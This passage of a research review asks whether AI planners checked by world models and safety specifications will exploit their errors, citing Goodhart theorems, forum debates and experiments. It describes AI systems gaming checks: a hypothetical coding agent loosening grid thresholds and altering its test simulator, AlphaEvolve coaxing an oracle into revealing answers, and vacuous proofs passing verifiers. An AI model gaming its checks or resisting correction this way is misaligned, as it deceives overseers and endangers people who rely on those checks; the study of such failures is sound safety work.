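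Plans that gain resources tend to run longer because the planner must acquire the resources before using them. If a model fails once in 100,000 half-hour steps, the formula of Dalrymple and colleagues guarantees a one-day plan with 99.95% probability, but a one-year plan with only 84%. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a "safe horizon" within which a model cannot misrank policies by more than a chosen tolerance, so a planner that looks beyond that horizon loses this protection. In a simulated task in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), planners overestimated their returns by about 2.1 to 2.2 when they looked ten steps ahead and by 2.4 to 2.6 when they looked thirty steps ahead, although the two ranges come from partly different sets of models.

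Reactions are perhaps the hardest to model. Even without people, an action can change what the model describes. Manheim and Garrabrant note that enough windmills in one area slow the wind, so earlier measurements no longer apply. People also react on purpose. In the (possibly legendary) story of the cobra effect, the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras. On the grid, battery owners might hold out for higher prices once they notice that the operator needs all of them, or a regulator might step in when the plan is half complete. The engineers' records would contain no such reactions if no past schedule had given anyone a reason to react.

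*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum post, proposes the same common cause. More complicated or more heavily optimised plans probably have larger effects on the world and are probably harder to evaluate. The post also gives the counterexample that a very good plan may be easier to evaluate if it comes with a formal proof. Such a proof only partly helps with a checked planner, because it is about the world model.

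### What the objective leaves out

A planner can also do harm with a perfectly accurate model. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns against blaming an inaccurate world model when the real problem is a missing safety objective. High-scoring plans tend to be the ones that violate a missing objective. Russell (2014) argues in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system that optimises some variables will often push the others to extreme values, and the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of them.

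Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, resources are limited, every attribute uses some of them, and the objective mentions only some of the attributes. If optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the system could improve its score by lowering an unmentioned attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned one.

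Their example is a website that ranks content. The designer values four things equally: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100, none can fall below zero, and the objective counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 3 each and the other two at 6 each, for a total of 18. As the system shifts resources, the total can at first rise to 20, with all four at 5. The objective keeps increasing beyond that point, so the system continues until revenue and engagement reach 7.1 each and the other two reach zero. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

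A safety specification sets minimums for some attributes of a plan. If it requires Y minutes of backup power and the objective counts only money, the cheapest schedule will keep exactly Y minutes, even if human operators used to keep more as a margin. If the engineers set Y slightly too low, every optimised schedule will have slightly too little backup. An attribute that appears in neither the objective nor the specification, such as competition in the market for flexible demand, can fall as far as is physically or commercially possible.

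In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth doubts that the result is as bad as it sounds. A second theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives a condition under which optimisation does unlimited damage if the floors are low enough. Neth points out that the floors may be high enough to prevent a loss. If all four quantities on the website start at 2, for example, the total rises from 8 to 14.1, and the designer is better off. The theorem's condition also excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value.

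Neth's alternative condition is that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible state in which it reaches its minimum is worse than today's. If so, optimisation must eventually make things worse. The end of all competition in a regional power market might well meet this condition, but slightly dirtier air near one power station might not. Neither version specifies how long the decline takes.

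Strictly speaking, the model in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* allows improvements that require no sacrifice as long as some resources are unused, though a commenter objects that it doesn't. The sacrifices begin once the planner has used up those resources, so a planner that stops after the easy improvements may never sacrifice anything.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes how this could happen at a power company. A coding agent maintains the grid's software, and its objective counts outages and the results of simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random could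 hardly do such damage, because getting any code change accepted takes skill.

Marklund and colleagues' main theorem puts a lower limit on the information a designer must supply to make an objective safe for such an agent. The limit is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of outcomes the designer must cover because any one of them may be out of reach. They think the second factor could be in the billions. But if an arbitrary objective scored 0.01 and safety required 0.5, the first factor would be 2.3 bits, and the limit for a billion outcomes would be less than 300 megabytes. The limit becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are so rare that specifying one takes terabytes, as they suggest it does. The theorem also assumes that the value of one group of outcomes gives no information about the value of another, which is rarely true of things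 people care about.

### An example with 10,000 plans

An example with invented numbers shows how much a planner's choice can differ from a random draw. Of 10,000 plans, 9,900 are ordinary and 100 are far-reaching. Of these, 99 ordinary plans and 80 far-reaching ones are harmful. A safety check catches 95% of the harmful plans of each kind and passes every safe plan.

| | Ordinary | Far-reaching |
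|---|---|---|
| All plans | 9,900 | 100 |
| Harmful plans | 99 | 80 |
| Harmful plans that pass (on average) | 4.95 | 4 |
| Safe plans, all of which pass | 9,801 | 20 |
| Harmful share of passing plans | 0.05% | 17% |

On average, 9,829.95 plans pass, and 8.95 of them are harmful. A plan drawn at random from those that pass is harmful about 0.09% of the time. If far-reaching plans score highest and the planner picks a far-reaching plan that passes, that plan is harmful 17% of the time, more than 180 times as often.

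In the model, this jump occurs even though the check catches harmful far-reaching plans at the same rate as harmful ordinary ones. The far-reaching group started with four harmful plans for every safe one, so a check that misses one harmful plan in twenty still leaves one harmful plan for every five safe ones.

If the check is instead weaker for far-reaching plans and catches only 70% of the harmful ones, then 24 harmful and 20 safe far-reaching plans pass, and the planner's choice is harmful 55% of the time. A plan picked at random from all the passing plans would still be harmful only 0.3% of the time, so an engineer who tested the check on random plans might never notice the weakness. The argument's third premise, that models and specifications are least accurate for far-reaching plans, accounts only for the rise from 17% to 55%.

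The result depends heavily on the assumption that 80 of the 100 far-reaching plans are harmful, and nobody has measured such a figure for a real planner. If only ten were harmful, the 17% would fall to 0.55%. If 80 were harmful but the planner chose a far-reaching plan only half the time, it would fall to about 8%. To lower the risk from far-reaching plans to 0.09%, the risk from a blind draw, the check would have to catch about 99.98% of the harmful ones.

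### Heavy-tailed errors

Several theorems describe how hard selection affects the true value of the chosen option when each option's score is its true value plus an error. The effect depends largely on the error's *tail*, meaning how often very large errors occur. Normally distributed errors have a light tail, so fewer than 1% of those that exceed four standard deviations also exceed five. With a heavy tail, the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential, so enormous errors are less rare.

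Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the error in a score is independent of the true value, the effect of selecting for high scores depends on the tails of the two distributions. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value a sufficiently lighter one, demanding ever higher scores eventually yields options that are no better on average than random ones, because an extreme score is much more likely to come from an extreme error than from an extreme true value. If the error's tail is light enough and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options grows without limit as the required score rises.

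El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimate how selectively one can safely choose options by score. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a correlation of 0.99 between score and true value makes it safe to select the top 14% but no smaller share, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed, the paper's formula implies that a correlation of 0.99 would be enough to safely select the top two options in 100 billion. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest that systems that change their own environment may create heavy tails through feedback, as when recommendations alter what users want.

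These results do not apply directly to a safety check. The model error e(x) is a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1 and cannot have a heavy tail. An unbounded score such as money saved can have heavy-tailed errors, but those errors would directly lead to schedules that save less than predicted. A loophole arises only if those schedules also wrongly pass the check.

It therefore matters more whether large errors go together with harmful plans, and if they do, light tails are no protection. All the errors in Arbital's ten options are normal, yet taking the highest estimate does worse than a blind draw, because the wild estimates belong to the bad options. Kwa and colleagues construct a milder case, in which options with true values between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2 and all other options have none. Very high scores then come almost entirely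 from the middling options. The average true value of the selected options approaches 1 and goes no higher. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but even among the middling options, selection favours those near 1.)

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes a case where the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the true value is lowest. In that case, strong selection drives the true value to its minimum.

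Some evidence from language models also points to this kind of dependence. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training, appear to have light tails. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, strong optimisation should have kept improving the answers, but earlier experiments by other researchers found that it eventually made them worse. Kwa and colleagues think errors and quality are most likely not independent, although they could not rule out heavy tails in the reward models used in those experiments.

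### From Goodhart's law to loss of control

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) link these results in an argument that ends with humans losing control of general-purpose AI. Training never fully achieves the objective that developers write down, and the written objective never fully captures what they want. Under strong optimisation, these gaps can make further progress on the objective harmful. Self-preservation and greater capability help with most objectives, so the system would also tend to resist correction. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

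It is hard to dispute that some gap exists, but the argument that it leads to harm is much weaker. Maier and colleagues say that nobody can know the tail of the gap in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal. They still call the harmful case a "plausible default", but not knowing the tail is no evidence that it is heavy. Their positive argument is that the gap can grow in any of the many directions the objective leaves open. Like the omitted-variable result, this argument works only if those directions compete with what the objective counts. They acknowledge that the theorems they rely on cover only particular families of distributions. The argument about resisting correction is also subject to the limits of the power-seeking theorems.

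Their argument is about systems that should satisfy human preferences in general. A minimum-voltage rule is far easier to write down than those preferences, so the gap may be much smaller for a grid planner. On the other hand, they leave out a system's effects on its environment because they consider the research too preliminary. Those effects include people's reactions, which are a major reason to expect errors in far-reaching plans.

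### When the link fails

According to Arbital, nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. It gives a counterexample from the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, in which a visible score and a hidden value follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation. The option with the highest score will usually have a less extreme value than its score suggests, but it is still the best choice and will probably be very good. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi, the correlation between score and value among the selected options shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, while their expected value keeps rising. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. In a joint normal distribution, however, errors have the same typical size at every score, which is not true of far-reaching plans according to the loophole argument.

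Selection also does little harm when the best plan beats its rivals by more than the uncertainty in the estimates, as Smith and Winkler's figures show. Arbital notes that the same is true when the options share most of their errors. If a model overstates the savings of every schedule by £1 million, the ranking stays correct. Shared errors matter more for a safety check, which compares each plan with a fixed limit. If a model understates every schedule's risk by the same amount, many unsafe schedules could pass.

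Some far-reaching plans are easy to model. A new transmission line has large effects on a grid, but well-tested power-flow equations predict most of them. A planner that gained its advantage only through such projects would not particularly tend to choose plans with large errors. Harmful plans might still pass at the example's 17% rate if they were common enough to begin with, so good predictions must be paired with a specification that covers the harms.

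The link also fails if far-reaching plans do not score higher. If buying up flexible demand costs as much as it saves, it does not raise the plan's score, and the risk in the example returns to about 0.09%. A stronger optimiser also does not always find more error. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, a gradient-based optimiser combined with random sampling was no more over-optimistic than sampling alone. The gradient-based optimiser without sampling was the most over-optimistic planner at the two longer horizons, but only by a small margin.

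## Does the planner have to be looking for errors?

The calculations so far don't require the planner to know that a loophole is a loophole. A safety check is *adversarially robust* if it holds up even against inputs that someone has chosen to make it fail. Many people find it odd to demand this robustness when nobody is attacking the check. A bank needs it because thieves exist, but whether a grid operator needs it against its own scheduling software depends on how the software produces its schedules.

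AI safety researchers have argued about this for years, largely on the online forum LessWrong. In the discussion of *Useful does not mean secure*, a post there, one participant found it strange to assume that an AI will be hostile and far more powerful than its makers, and then try to secure it. They thought this should be the last resort, after every attempt to avoid building such a system. Another replied that Yudkowsky doesn't expect such systems to be easy to avoid, and wants methods that still work if developers accidentally create far more optimisation than they intended.

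### Diamonds and liemonds

One example from the forum appears in the arguments for both positions. An AI has learned to value diamonds, and its evaluator, the part that scores plans, scores ordinary plans correctly. But the evaluator also gives full credit for "liemonds", clever fakes that take far fewer resources to make. By making liemonds, the AI can score many times higher than it could with diamonds.

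People who expect this problem point to the part of the AI that searches for the highest-scoring plan. Suppose the AI must choose between simulating other superintelligences, finding better ways to make diamonds, and finding ways to make liemonds. A careful AI rejects the simulation, because a simulated superintelligence might manipulate it, and chooses liemonds because it can make more of them. It has no malice towards its makers, and it has done nothing wrong by the standard of its own evaluator.

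The other side accepts that the flaw exists but asks why the AI would think of liemonds at all. In training, rewards for diamonds strengthened the habits of thought that had led to diamonds, such as studying geology. Making liemonds takes a different process, and no reward ever strengthened a thought about it. The AI could direct its effort in countless ways, most of them unrelated to the flaw, so the other side considers it a mistake to assume that the AI will choose the one that leads to it.

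The first side replies that a capable planner comes up with new ideas. Someone may learn from living people to care about saving lives, yet conclude that freezing heads for later upload into a computer would save many. An AI that can think of opening a print shop to make money can also think of printing counterfeit notes. The other side agrees that the AI can think of counterfeiting, but denies that it would be particularly motivated to.

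Much of this disagreement comes from the stipulation that liemonds need a process of their own. On a grid, real and fake backup power can come from the same process. Suppose the planner can meet the rule on backup power either by keeping power stations at part load or by buying contracts for home batteries, and the world model counts every contracted battery as full. If the contracts are cheaper, the cheapest schedule relies on them heavily. On a very cold evening, many owners would already have drained their batteries, so some of that backup would not be there when needed. The planner can arrive at this schedule just by looking for cheap backup power, since it already buys battery contracts every day.

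### Caring about diamonds or about scores

Alex Turner, the first author of the permutation theorems about keeping options open, thinks designers create much of the problem themselves. Turner's *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* compares two imaginary children. "Evaluation-child" cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard, and "value-child" cares about working hard. The mother's ratings have flaws. For example, she finds the gym teacher attractive and unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve him. As evaluation-child gets cleverer, he can find and use more of these flaws, while value-child gains nothing from them.

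Turner calls the first design *grader optimisation*, meaning that high ratings are the main or only thing the AI pursues. Turner thinks trying to make a rater good enough for such an AI is hopeless, and has the same objection to any method that picks the highest-rated of all possible plans, because some of those plans would fool the rater. Rating a handful of plans and choosing the best is not grader optimisation.

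Value-child can still make mistakes, but Turner argues that an AI that can think about its own thinking would not go looking for them. It can predict that some lines of thought would mislead it, such as imagining in detail a superintelligence built to persuade it. It avoids such lines of thought because being misled would leave it with fewer diamonds. In a comment that Turner quotes, Vivek Hebbar suggests that an evaluator that accounts for its own flaws could give a low score to the plan "search widely and do whatever scores highest", because it would predict that the search will turn up something that fools it.

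The researcher Rohin Shah disagrees in a reply to Turner's side, collected in *All of cfoster0's Comments + Replies*. Shah argues that the problems of grader optimisation return in a slightly different form when designers try to give an AI values directly. He says an AI that never questions its rater is simply pursuing high ratings, so it is not working against itself. And if an AI can question its rater, an AI given values directly can question those values, so the ability to reflect does not favour either design.

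Even when a checked planner reflects, it protects only what it cares about. A planner that wants real savings has a reason to avoid errors in U, where the model overstates a schedule's savings. It has no such reason to avoid a positive model error e or specification gap g. If the model understates the risk of a blackout, and customers would bear the cost instead of the operator, the planner can reflect carefully about money and still lose nothing by submitting a schedule that is a loophole.

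Turner's own proposal for training a diamond-making AI has the same limit. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* counts an AI that makes lots of diamonds as a success even if it kills everyone, because the proposal only addresses whether simple training methods can give an AI a chosen goal. To extend the protection to the safety check, designers would also have to make the planner care about safety. That might be wise, but part of the appeal of guaranteed safe AI was that nobody would have to trust the planner.

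### How the planner comes up with plans

Both sides agree that the evaluator must be adversarially robust if a planner in effect runs every possible future through it and strongly favours the highest scores. They disagree about whether capable AI systems will work that way. Turner's side considers such a search wasteful and, at any realistic scale, impossible. Its opponents reply that clever approximations can achieve much the same result, and that there is no reason for an approximation to miss the loopholes in particular.

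Turner sketches an alternative in rough code. The AI starts with an empty plan, and a generative model proposes five changes. The AI accepts a change if it raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats this until the generative model finds no further improvements. The code still accepts changes according to a score, even though it doesn't search over all plans, so any restraint has to come from the proposals. On the grid, a proposal might replace a little more part-loaded generation with battery contracts. Each such change saves a little money and looks much like the one before it, but after a few hundred, the schedule may depend on batteries that would be empty.

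The forum user cfoster0 uses image generation to illustrate why it matters how a planner proposes plans. The most likely output of a program that generates faces is a normal human face. Others object that a planner resembles a search for the image that scores highest on a face detector, and they expect that image to look monstrous. A planner can also combine the two by generating many candidates and keeping the one with the highest score.

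The risk from this combination depends on how many candidates the planner compares. Suppose one proposal in a million is a loophole that passes the check and scores higher than any safe plan. A planner that compares five proposals submits a loophole about once in 200,000 attempts. With 10,000 proposals the chance is 1%, with a million it is 63%, and with ten million a loophole is practically certain. None of these planners is looking for errors. A language model that suggests a few schedules would therefore rarely submit this kind of loophole, but the same model could do so regularly if a search program called it millions of times.

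The rate of one in a million may not stay fixed, either. If developers train the model on the scores of its plans, it will learn to propose whatever scores well, including plans that benefit from errors in the scores. In another example from the forum, an evaluator overrates blue diamonds. An AI trained on its scores develops habits that favour blue, and if it later finds blue paint, it may paint its diamonds. Turner's side answers that an AI can learn to exploit only the errors it encounters in training. An AI that never made counterfeit money in training, for example, never received a high score for it. This is a fair point about rare errors, but it is less reassuring about common ones like the full batteries, which a planner would encounter early in training.

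It is also unclear whether an AI would keep relying on habits as it became more capable. In a comment under Turner's post, a critic imagines value-child moving to a tropical island, where he has recorded lectures but none of the classroom cues that used to trigger his good habits. To keep working, he has to make hard work an explicit goal and plan for it. The critic expects mature AI systems to do the same, working out what their habits are for and optimising for that. Another commenter replies that the decision to adopt such a goal would itself have to come from learned habits.

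In a related argument from cfoster0's collection, Thane Ruthenis says that no fixed set of habits can cope with a sufficiently varied training environment, so training has to produce something that generates new habits in the service of a goal. cfoster0 is less convinced, because engineers have repeatedly built specialised systems for tasks that supposedly required a general agent. For a grid operator, engineers have good reason to use explicit search whether or not an AI would develop it by itself, because the operator wants the cheapest schedule and can write down its cost as a formula.

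### Ability and incentive

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, described the issue more generally in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many plans for making a main AI system safe rely on a second machine-learning system, the helper, to train or check it. FAR.AI separately rates how well the main system could exploit flaws in the helper and how much incentive it would have to do so. It calls the ratings subjective.

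| Method | Ability | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the main system | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplified imitation, in which a model consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools that only evaluate the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

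The main system's ability to exploit the helper's errors depends on computing power and on how much it knows about the helper. Its incentive is high when it is trained to raise the helper's output. Neither requires anything like a wish to deceive, since FAR.AI notes that the adversary in practice may be "a relatively stupid optimization process", such as the algorithm that adjusts a model during training.

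Amplified imitation is the closest match to Turner's value-child. The model has good information about its own weaknesses but has an incentive to avoid questions that would make its copies fail. FAR.AI still sees some risk, because an error in one answer could spread to all the answers that rely on it.

FAR.AI expects auditing tools to be difficult to exploit because the main system may have little information about the tests and cannot learn by repeated attempts. A verifier that examines a finished plan once resembles such a tool, but a planner that has to supply a proof needs access to both the world model and the specification. If it receives a counterexample after each failure and may submit again, it also gets repeated attempts. Its ability to exploit errors is therefore closer to high than to low. The proof checker is less exposed because it is a short program rather than a machine-learning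 system, and FAR.AI's best guess in 2023 was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit every machine-learning system that did anything non-trivial. However, the world model and the specification remain exposed.

### Useful regions and badly modelled regions

If errors in the safety specification are common among plans that gain resources, a planner with a strong interest in resources will run into them even if it has no interest in errors. Instrumental incentives are therefore an answer to the objection that most directions a planner could optimize in have nothing to do with the flaws.

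This answer holds even on the account of learning that Turner's side prefers. Training is unlikely to create a habit of exploiting one particular flaw, because that habit is rewarded only where the flaw occurs. But training could well strengthen a habit of gathering money or control, because that habit is rewarded in many tasks. The loophole argument combines two dangers that Turner treats separately, instrumental convergence and the optimizer's curse. An AI that wants paperclips may disempower people because that is useful to it, and Turner attributes this to instrumental convergence, not to the optimizer's curse.

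The incentive makes loopholes more likely only if the useful plans and the badly modelled plans overlap more than they would by chance. Suppose that one passing plan in 100,000 is a loophole, and that the planner chooses at random from the most useful 1% of passing plans. If that 1% contains 1% of all loopholes, the planner chooses a loophole as often as it would by drawing from all passing plans. If it contains half of them, the rate rises to one in 2,000. If it contains none, the incentive makes the planner safer than a random draw. Even if it contains every loophole, the rate cannot exceed one in 1,000. A planner that then picks the cheapest plan in the group could exceed that rate, for the same reasons that the planner chose cheap unsafe schedules in the previous section.

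Some overlap is likely, because unusually large savings tend to lie outside the engineers' data. But engineers also want to understand whatever is valuable. Electricity prices, for example, matter to everyone in the market, and people have studied them far more closely than most things a schedule could affect. So a planner that gained influence over prices might be working in one of the better-modelled parts of the system, at least until its own purchases changed how other traders behaved.

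Engineers could measure part of the overlap by comparing the world model's prediction errors on schedules that gain control over some resource with its errors on schedules that do not. Past operation may contain very few schedules that gain control, so engineers would have to run some, at least in a detailed simulator. The simulator would need to model how traders and customers react better than the world model does, or it would share the errors they were trying to find.

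## What has been observed when AI systems optimise against models and checks?

Researchers have tested parts of the loophole argument separately. Most experiments examine whether a search selects plans that only look good, either because a learned world model mispredicts their effects or a written check leaves something out. A few look for instrumental behaviour, such as evading shutdown or taking computing power.

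### Plans that work only in the model

In an early example, *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game where monsters throw fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that sometimes stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all, but these did not work in the real game. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, describes the same hazard for learned models in general.

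*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* measured how this happens during a single search. In its main task, Wall, an agent has to go through a door to get from one room to another. A standard planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to the goal, and draws 300 more from around those. It normally stops after 30 rounds. The researchers gave it 148 problems and carried out its current plan in a simulator after every round. The plan succeeded on 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking over the first 30 rounds.

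The planner had a working plan in at least one round for 122 of the problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those. The researchers could compare the two plans in 61 cases, and the model gave the failing plan the better score in all of them. These figures compare a long search with a shorter one, not with a random draw from the plans that the model approves. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the random-hit assumption, under which more search should not make a wrong prediction more likely.

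If the safety specification required only that the agent end up at the goal, a verifier using the same world model would pass these failing plans, because the model predicts that they succeed. The researchers also tried several warning scores computed from the model's predictions. Given one failing plan and one working plan, the best of these scores picked out the failing one 56% of the time on Wall and 63% of the time on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, compared with 50% for guessing. The planner had optimised the predicted ending to look like the goal, so the predicted ending of a failing plan looked about as realistic as a real image.

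Some of the failing plans on Wall used actions outside the range of the training data. When the researchers limited actions to that range, the share of previously solved problems that the planner lost fell from 52% to 37%. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were out of range, and the limit left the loss at 16%. The planner had combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model predicted wrongly. The errors on Wall arose because some position labels in the training data disagreed with the images. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected labels, the success rate was 82%.

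The researchers could also repair the planner without changing the labels. A small separate network inferred which actions must have produced the predicted states, and the researchers penalised the planner when its planned actions did not match. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76%. Not every planner needed repair. In six of the thirteen combinations they tried, the final plan lost at most 8% of the solved problems, and in two it lost none.

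### Misjudged plans and missed plans

A planner can also fail because it never tries a good plan. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguished this failure from scoring errors by having the model score a solution known to work. If that solution scores better than everything the planner tried, the planner missed it, but if it scores worse than a plan that failed, the model misjudged at least one of the two.

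The results differed sharply between tasks. On PushT, where the planner must push a T-shaped block into position, 17 of 20 failures in one set of problems were missed solutions. On a second set, with trajectories that neither of two models had seen in training, missed solutions made up 29 of 34 failures for one model and 23 of 28 for the other. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, the known solution never scored better than the planner's own candidates. The scoring rule worked well there on real outcomes, ranking a success above a failure 94% of the time, but only 54% of the time when applied to the model's predictions of those outcomes.

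On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues got better results when they did not use the model to choose among plans. They retrieved recorded demonstrations with similar start and end positions. Averaging the 30 nearest ones and executing the result without consulting the model solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting the model choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87. This gap does not measure the selection effect exactly, because averaging demonstrations, unlike picking one at random, also cancels some of the differences between them.

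Jia and colleagues also give an approximate formula for the optimizer's curse. With N about equally good candidates and independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, the winner is overrated by about

σ√(2 log N).

For 9,000 candidates this is 4.3σ, and for four times as many it is 4.6σ, so under this formula the size of the errors matters far more than the number of candidates searched. But the formula assumes a fixed set of candidates. The planner on Wall drew each round of candidates from around its previous top-rated ones, so it could home in on a region that the model rated too highly.

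Both studies include Wall, and their diagnoses are compatible, though they look opposite. Jia and colleagues found that 19 of 25 failures there were missed solutions. A planner can move from a working plan to a failing one that scores better, and never try a third plan that works and scores better still. The type of failure also depends on the model, since lowering the numerical precision of the PushT models turned most of their failures from missed solutions into misjudgements.

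When they placed the goal on PushT twice as far away, half of one model's failures became misjudgements. This fits the claim that models are less accurate for longer plans, although pushing a block further is still not a far-reaching plan.

A planner can also find actions that its model overrates near the training data, even when it looks only one step ahead. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) took 10,000 single steps from the training data of each of several environments. For each step, the researchers searched near the recorded action for another action that the model predicted would lead closer to the recorded outcome than the recorded action would. They found such actions at substantial rates in several settings. When they carried out a sample of these actions, the results could differ from the recorded outcome.

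All these models learned from recorded data, mostly images, and nobody has audited their contents the way engineers would audit a model of a power grid. We can therefore infer little from their failure rates about power-flow equations. The rates are more relevant to the parts of a grid model that engineers would have to learn from data, such as customer behaviour.

### Programs that exploit the checking code

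People also make mistakes in checks they write by hand. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites computer programs, an evaluator written by the user scores each new version, and the best-scoring programs become the starting point for the next round. The system matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several. The researchers also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem.

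Some flaws came from approximation. A problem may require a function to be positive everywhere, but a program can test it only at a finite number of points. A function that dips below zero between those points passes the test. Rounding causes similar trouble. For one problem, the researchers compared a fast evaluator that used rounded decimals with a slower one that used exact fractions, and described the fast one as leaky.

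The researchers anticipated other exploits and blocked them. One problem was to find how many infinitely long cylinders of equal width can all touch one another. Two nearly parallel cylinders may meet extremely far away, where numerical inaccuracies could make a false solution look correct, so the researchers required all contacts to lie within a cube with sides of length 100. In a problem about distances between the corners of a polygon, they adjusted the score so that AlphaEvolve could not gain by moving some corners extremely close together or far apart. These are probably the clearest cases in which an unusual solution would have reached a weak part of the check. The solutions would have been unusual in their geometry and would not have involved resources.

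The most elaborate exploit occurred in a guessing game in which AlphaEvolve had to write a program that identified hidden mathematical functions. The program earned 1,000 units for each correct answer and paid 1 unit to see a function's value at a point. For 10 units it could question an "oracle", a cheap language model that knew the function and had instructions to answer only simple questions. The early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones used wordings that sometimes led the oracle to repeat the function in its answer, and the best programs simply got it to do so as quickly as possible. The researchers closed the loophole by restricting the oracle to yes-or-no answers, but it often answered wrongly, especially on harder questions.

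An evaluator can also work correctly but test the wrong thing, which is a specification gap rather than a model error. The researchers asked for a program that would place as few rectangular tiles as possible on a square grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. They told AlphaEvolve that the program had to work for grids of any size, but scored it only on grids whose side length was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found solutions that were optimal for every perfect square, but one such program gave inconsistent results at other sizes.

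The same kind of search can help people find their own mistakes. In a problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew the exact boundary of a certain region and used AlphaEvolve to confirm it. When its results did not match, they realised they had overlooked the consequences of the requirement that each polynomial's roots sum to zero. An engineer could likewise run an intensive search against a safety specification before anyone relies on it, and inspect the highest-scoring results.

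These individual cases don't establish how often AlphaEvolve exploited its evaluators, but they show that even a deterministic evaluator written by experts can contain errors that an ordinary search for high scores will find.

### Valid proofs of very little

A formal proof covers every case, including those that tests miss, but a proof checker will accept a valid proof of an empty statement. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer can add a *postcondition*, a formal statement of what must be true of a program's result, and Dafny tries to prove that it always holds.

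Researchers reproduced an existing method for generating Dafny programs, using the language model Claude Opus 4.7. The model attempted each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, ten times. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition, so the verifier had established properties such as termination but nothing general about whether the answers were right. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification. On harder problems, the share with some postcondition roughly doubled, to just over 10%, but the share that referred to the specification stayed below 3%.

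Vempaty and colleagues trace this to the method's example prompt, which contains a program without a postcondition. The model was following the example, not gaming the verifier. The result therefore shows that "verified" can mean very little, but it is not evidence of a selection effect.

They also tested their own stricter system, which rejects a program unless at least one postcondition refers to the specification. On two sets of problems in the programming language Rust, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests, though some of those failures may have causes other than a poor specification. In one of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification is too weak and accepts any number that is not negative, so a program that always returns 0 passes.

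*Re:Form* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to train language models to write Dafny specifications, gives examples of postconditions of the form "A or true". These hold whatever A is, so they pass the verifier without constraining what the program does. A system rewarded whenever the verifier accepted its work would have an obvious reason to write such specifications.

Contradictory assumptions are harder to spot. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an AI system that translates mathematical theorems into formal language. In one case, the formal theorem passed a check that translated it back into ordinary language to test whether it was faithful to the original. A later review of the proof showed that two of the theorem's hypotheses contradicted each other. The proof was valid but worthless, because anything can be proved from contradictory hypotheses.

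A grid operator could face the same problem. If a safety proof takes the engineers' assumptions about wind and customer behaviour as premises, and two of them contradict each other, then every schedule can be proved safe. The test in *Beyond LLM Judge* would work here too, which replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary claim and checks whether the proof is still valid. If it is, the proof does not depend on the conclusion, most likely because the premises contradict each other.

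### Instrumental behaviour during training

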